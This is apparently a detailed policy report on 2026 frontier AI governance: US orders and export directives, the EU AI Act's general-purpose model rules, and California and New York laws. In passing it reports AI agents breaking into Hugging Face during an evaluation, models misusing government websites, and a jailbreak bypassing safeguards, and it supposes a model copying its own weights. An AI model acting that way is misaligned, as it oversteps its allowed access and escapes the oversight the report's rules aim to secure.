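The administration took a similar approach to exports. Shortly before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In June 2026 the department claimed broader authority over AI models than it had under Biden.

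### Mythos and the order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology firms could use it, according to *License to model* (2026), an account of the period by the law firm HSF Kramer. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and a less cautious developer could have released it.

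The episode divided the administration. The Washington Examiner reported in May that some officials wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", requiring approval before sale. The administration then shelved a draft order after White House officials and industry raised concerns, according to EY, an accounting and consulting firm.

Trump signed a weaker version, Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the NSA uses the test, after consulting other officials, to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it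 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose who gets early access.

Cyber ability is the only criterion in the definition of a covered model. A model that could help design a biological virus, or one that evades its developer's control, falls outside the arrangement unless it is also good at hacking. The review starts when a company plans a release, so it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The order did more for defence, giving the same agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, to find software flaws and distribute repairs.

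The White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The Cato Institute's Juan Londono welcomed the voluntary approach but called the NSA director's discretion over covered models a "dangerous precedent".

### The directive of 12 June

Days after the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users. It also released Fable 5, essentially the same model with added safeguards, to the public. The company had first given the government a preview of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an open letter asking for more regulation to block unsafe releases.

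On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company said officials had not given it details of their security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

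Press reports traced the directive to a warning from another American company, which anonymous officials identified as Amazon. Its researchers had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards and gave access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic responded that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models also had it.

On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the ban to let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after 18 days. OpenAI also restricted access at the government's request, at first limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company described this as a short-term step.

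The legal basis is much less secure than the quick compliance suggests. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly often to chip companies selling to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on both a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

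Both grounds have to be read very broadly to support the letter. An export normally means that something leaves the country, or that a foreigner receives technology. A Fable user receives only answers, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. Commerce said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would bring remote access under the law, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had the power. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

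On the other side, Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these reported abilities could plausibly interest a foreign intelligence service. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, and the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian staff had lost access. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, which made a judge less likely to settle the question.

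### Whether a release now needs approval

On 4 December 2026 the newsletter Transformer suggested that federal approval for releasing advanced AI models had become normal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) included an item on a Senate bill that would require a licence for such releases, and remarked in a parenthesis that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The item gave no evidence for this.

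This is wrong as a statement of law. Section 3(c) of Order 14409 says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. But the clause limits only its own section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Those included the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used ten days later.

The remark plausibly describes practice for American models that are very good at hacking. Anthropic cooperated before releasing its model and still received the directive. OpenAI complied with a request two weeks later, when every developer knew that the government could issue a directive instead. HSF Kramer advises companies that refusing the voluntary review now carries a significant risk. The evidence for the autumn is thinner, and consists mainly of VandeHei's report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several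 models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, also implies that the government can already stop a dangerous release, since he objects that a bill Anthropic was circulating would arguably make this legally harder.

If so, the power's effect depends on whether a developer can check its users' nationality. A licence requirement for foreigners became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not. The company has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data. A developer that can identify its foreign users could obey a similar directive and keep selling to Americans, including American criminals. It would still lose its foreign revenue and the work of its foreign engineers. That threat is probably enough to make most companies cooperate, but only while they would rather negotiate than sue.

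### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, five days after the AI companies signed their accord at the White House. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The force is a committee led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members named that day were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The committee reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It has no powers beyond those its members hold in their other jobs.

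Within a week, the force's language became firmer. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the force told companies that they must report and fix such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Because no law backs the obligation, it is closer to a strong request.

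The accord had no deadlines until the force met the six signatories on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date.

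These dates are an improvement because anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they are still voluntary, and none applies to the audit itself. Each company will also hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check. An auditor hired early might improve those standards, but a company could also choose one who won't object to weak ones.

### What the president said

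Orders and directives depend on the president's view of the danger, so companies can learn more about their future from a president's remarks than from a senator's. Trump's remarks varied considerably in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the tech companies' AI accord, calling it "almost like a constitution", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord's text said it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

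In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

He went from dismissing the risk to managing it, but throughout he preferred arrangements that his own officials could tighten or loosen without a new law.

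### Adaptation or improvisation

On a favourable reading, an administration that strongly disliked regulation changed course when the facts changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after the Mythos announcement among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. The government had an order in place about two months after the announcement. The government also restricted a model within days of its public release, faster than any legislature could have, and then eased the restriction in stages.

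Critics from different political camps think the government was improvising. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls it "vibe policymaking". He points out that the weakness that prompted the June directive also existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. Either the directive was unnecessary, or officials had ignored the problem for eight months. A possible answer is that the same jailbreak does more harm when it unlocks a more capable model, but the government has never published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered this.

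*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, adds that the administration has gutted relevant agencies and is susceptible to outside interests. Suspicion of favouritism is understandable, because in February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were not only punishing Anthropic, although Anthropic received an order with a 90-minute deadline rather than a request.

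Bailey thinks a sound process would settle in advance who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse. The two measures of June 2026 meet these criteria unevenly.

| Question | Order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | The commerce secretary |
| On what evidence? | A classified test, shared with developers "as appropriate" | Not disclosed |
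| With what notice? | Up to 30 days of government access before release to partners | 90 minutes |
| With what recourse? | None, but a developer may decline to take part | A licence application, negotiation or a lawsuit |

The order is better than the directive that followed it, so the government abandoned its own process the first time it was alarmed. That is the strongest evidence for Bailey's side. There is also evidence for adaptation, but it mainly shows that officials can act fast, which matters less if they can't tell a serious danger from a minor one.

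The Commerce Department could fix part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department list the technical characteristics that concern it in a holding category of the export rules, so that every developer would know which capabilities require a licence. Bailey wants a scale for the severity of a model's weakness, with a set response at each level. Either change would make the next intervention more predictable, but would not have helped with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they were running in an internal evaluation and no export was imminent.

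## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Seven weeks after the US Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, the European Commission gained explicit power to order a model off the market, along with powers to inspect models and fine their developers. EU legislators had put these powers into the AI Act together with a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the first draft lacked.

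### How a law about uses came to cover models

In response to ChatGPT, legislators widened the draft to cover AI models as well as their uses, as Bertuzzi (2026) explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with duties for the developers of "foundation models", its term for models such as GPT-4.

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, and they did not want to burden Europe's few model developers just as they were starting to compete with American ones. Two of those developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the model rules. Supporters of the rules answered that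 a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect or repair the model, so a law aimed only at uses would put the duty on the wrong company. The case for model rules is even stronger for catastrophic risk, because thieves can steal a model's weights before it has any customers.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that placed light duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on those with the most powerful ones. The deal kept codes of conduct, but as a way to comply with the law instead of a substitute for it. Mistral and Aleph Alpha later signed the resulting code.

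### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies can't easily apply that definition, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a numerical threshold. A model usually counts if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), some models that meet these criteria are excluded and some that don't are included, and a large model that only forecasts the weather would probably fall outside the rules.

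This threshold is low. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", those whose unusually advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Recital 112*). Companies plan large training runs long in advance, so the Office should often hear about a model before training ends. A developer can argue that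 its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

A compute threshold alone would miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities, such as one distilled from a larger model with little compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission.

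The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the member states can veto. The original figure is still in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended up to 27 July 2026.

### What developers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

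These duties help customers and copyright holders but do little to prevent a catastrophe. The duties that matter for that are the heavier ones for models with systemic risk, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the machines that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

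### The Code of Practice

Words like "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" are too vague for engineers to apply, so the Act provides for a code of practice that makes the duties specific. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and other groups. According to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), the code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, leaving companies 23 days before the duties began.

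Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that declines must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and a company that signs can still break the law. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four heavier duties into measures.

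| Duty in the Act | Main measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test its abilities and tendencies, search open-endedly for unexpected behaviour, and usually bring in independent outside evaluators |
| Assess and mitigate risks | Set measurable danger levels, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
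| Protect the model | Name the attackers to defend against, including insiders, and guard the weights until the developer publishes or deletes them |

The most important rule governs whether a developer may proceed with a model. The developer writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each major risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, the developer defines levels of danger by what a model can do, and at least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then tests the model, leaves a margin for errors such as tests that understate its abilities, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and if necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it.

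This is the if-then rule from the companies' voluntary frameworks, in a form that a regulator can check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have retreated from their public pledges to pause unilaterally. But all three signed the Code, which commits them to stop when they judge a risk unacceptable, whatever their rivals do.

But the developer makes that judgement itself. The Code doesn't require a numerical limit, and a company may describe a risk as "moderate" without giving a probability. Companies could therefore accept quite different amounts of risk and still comply. Each would at least have to justify its risk levels to the AI Office in writing and explain every later change.

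Before release, the developer writes a model report. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. It must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office must receive the report by the day of release. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. For its most capable models, a developer normally updates the report at least every six months.

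An unusual exemption lets developers skip the security measures for any model weaker than one anyone can already download, since stealing it would give a thief nothing new. The exemption is sensible, but the best open models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by well under a year, so developers may soon be free to relax protection of even a leading model. The Act's general duty to provide adequate cybersecurity still applies.

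### Deadlines after an incident

The Code sets the deadline for a first report by the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

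The deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved. Developers have twice as long to report a death as a hack, probably because a hack may still be spreading, while it can take time to connect a death to a chatbot.

The deadlines depend on harm, so they clearly apply to a loss-of-control incident only when the model does damage. If a model tried to copy its own weights and failed, no deadline would clearly apply, although the developer might have to update its model report. This is a weakness because such near misses are some of the best early evidence about loss of control.

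### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that some of its measures go beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). The second complaint has some basis. For example, the Code requires companies to estimate when their models will reach the next danger level, which the Act doesn't specifically require. But the Code is optional, so Meta can comply with the Act in its own way as long as it convinces the Commission.

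Signing the Code has advantages. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and it has told companies that don't sign to expect more questions. The US administration complained that this amounted to forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

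### Which dates moved

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the law, because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply with parts of it. Legislators adopted the changes in 2026. The omnibus barely changed the rules for general-purpose models, so it was not a general retreat on AI.

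| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on apps that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

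The 16- and 12-month delays to the high-risk rules mostly affect discrimination and product safety. They matter somewhat for catastrophic risk, because the high-risk category includes AI that controls the safety of critical infrastructure. The model rules also have a transition period, under which models on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

The member states were late as well. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission their national contact point for AI supervision, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay is a serious problem for rules on hiring or credit scoring, which national authorities will mostly enforce, but it matters much less for frontier models, because the Commission supervises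 their developers directly. Centralising that job was a good decision, since 27 authorities could hardly all have hired people able to evaluate a frontier model.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission can take increasingly severe measures, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

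The Commission can fine a company that refuses access to a model, whereas the British and American institutes depend on companies' consent. This comparison slightly overstates the EU's advantage, because the institutes have years of practice in testing unreleased models, while the Commission's detailed procedures for evaluating models took effect only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

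A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Fines can reach 15 million euros or, for companies with annual worldwide turnover above 500 million euros, 3 per cent of that turnover. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than 9 billion euros. He also says that fines for ignoring requests for information are capped at 1 per cent, but the European Commission's *Article 101* allows the full 3 per cent for that too. The Commission must let a company respond to its preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

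The Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. Regulators often work this way, and companies may be franker in a discussion than in a formal reply drafted by lawyers. But with this approach, outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission is supervising patiently or doing nothing.

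### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler notes that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their heavier duties. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies.

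Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials asked how developers of the most advanced models prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators got, what companies did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Some leading developers got no request because the Office was already in close contact with them.

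More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Many had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. Some of those gaps may be lawful, because older models have until 2027. But publishing a summary is one of the few duties the public can check online, and companies were still failing to meet it after a year without enforcement. It is probably optimistic to assume that they did better on duties outsiders could not check.

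A request for information is a mild step that comes before any formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. The Commission had pursued no company for misconduct by late August, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, and a spokesman had publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, but it had announced no order or fine.

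### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models as a whole. The two numbers don't cover exactly the same work, but that difference can't explain the whole gap.

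The omnibus extended the Office's supervision to AI built into the largest online platforms and to AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, so the Office now supervises ChatGPT as well as the GPT models. It must compete for specialists with companies that can pay much more. To compensate, the Commission is drawing on the Scientific Panel and on specialised AI safety firms, and it has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

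Thirty-six people can read model reports from a few developers and ask good questions about them, but they would struggle to rerun the tests for several frontier models a year while also investigating an incident. Outside contractors could do some of the testing, but few people can evaluate these models, and the developers want to hire them too.

The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long a hard case might take. The law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and issued its first fine under the law, also against X, two years later. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act's model rules would come around the end of 2028. Still, Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. An investigation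 of an AI company could have the same effect, but the AI Office hadn't opened one by late 2026.

### The complaint that the rules are too heavy

Industry groups have long complained that the Act slows innovation and makes companies spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work. He thinks the delay may be worth it if Europeans can trust the models they get, but that depends on whether the compliance work makes the models safer.

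The paperwork is probably a smaller burden than it sounds, at least for the leading developers. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A company that already does what its documents describe will mostly have to organise and report its work. A company that doesn't will have more to do, but the extra work will come from keeping a promise it had already made.

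The complaint is more convincing for startups, which have no spare team to write reports. The drafters allowed for this by letting small and medium-sized firms give less detail, and few such firms train models above 10^25 FLOP. More of them will cross that threshold as training runs grow, unless the Commission raises it.

American opposition may do more to weaken the rules than the cost of compliance does. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had when the Commission acted against American companies under the EU's digital laws. The Commission would then have to weigh the safety case for fining a developer against the risk of a trade dispute.

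### The complaint that they are too weak

In November 2026 the nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check these declarations, such as those on training compute and test results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

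Critics are right that the rules rely on self-reporting, although supplying false information can carry the same maximum fine as breaking the rules. The threat of a fine deters lying, but it doesn't help when a company sincerely believes its own flawed tests. The AI Office can discover such a mistake only by running its own tests on the model, so the size of its evaluation unit matters a great deal.

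Another weakness is that the AI Office may get the full model report only on release day or a few weeks later, and a developer needs nobody's approval to release a model. Officials could then be reading about a dangerous ability when millions of people already have access to it. A defender of the Act could answer that the AI Office learns about large models through early notification and can ask questions during training. Bertuzzi also points out that scientists don't agree on how to prevent large-scale harm, so a licensing authority would have no settled standard to apply. That is a good reason not to require a full licence for every model, but it doesn't justify letting the report arrive on release day. A deadline 30 days earlier would be a small burden on companies and would give officials time to object.

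Other critics think the Commission may focus on the wrong risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology urged it not to devote its enforcement resources solely to cyberattacks and loss of control and neglect fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped the AI Office would not waste its limited capacity on "niche concerns" and would work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms. With its small staff, the Office can't satisfy these critics and the open letter's signatories equally. The argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk is that other EU authorities already deal with discrimination, privacy and platforms, but none of them can inspect a frontier model.

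Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover models that companies use only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. But the Act's heavier duties cover risks from a model's development, and the Code applies to a model's whole life. This uncertainty is one reason legal experts disputed whether the Act applied to the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the rules exclude internal use, a developer could run its most capable model in-house for months without the EU's safety duties applying.

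## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and other states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, which avoids the uncertainty about such use in the EU's rules. All three laws are milder than a Californian bill that failed in 2024, and the comparison is a fairly good guide to which rules state politicians were willing to enact.

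### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and versions of those models that someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying. The cost test kept startups and universities out. A run of 10^26 operations would also have fallen outside the bill once chips became cheap enough to bring its cost below $100 million.

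The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol before training such a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. The shutdown duty applied only to models the developer directly controlled, so it didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded. The bill let the state attorney general sue if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It also required developers to hire outside auditors, report incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

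Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Google and Meta also opposed it. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Economic Security California Action, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was a vocal supporter. After winning amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks.

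Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a strange reason for a veto that left models of every size unregulated. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is unlikely to have been decisive. He also said that methods for preventing catastrophes were still changing quickly, which is a better argument against writing detailed safety duties into a statute.

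### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on frontier models. According to CSIS, their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that the public and researchers needed much more information from developers, and favoured outside evaluations and legal protection for whistleblowers. The report gave Wiener recommendations that the governor himself had asked for, which he had lacked in 2024.

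Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. The Senate passed an early version 37–0 and approved the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts, so a high-revenue company can't avoid the second tier by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

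Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages models that might get around oversight during internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

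When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

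Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for warning the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover an engineer with no safety role who notices something alarming, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

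### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the first version was considerably stricter. That version banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). It also covered expensive models made by distillation.

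Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the act imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the act's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm with California's approach, and most of the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match those in California's SB 53 nearly word for word.

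New York's law improved on California's in some respects. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which gives the state grounds to challenge vague ones. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers pay the office's costs and must file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials. The office can write further rules, such as what companies must report after an incident. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power to write rules or source of money.

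### Illinois and the return of audits

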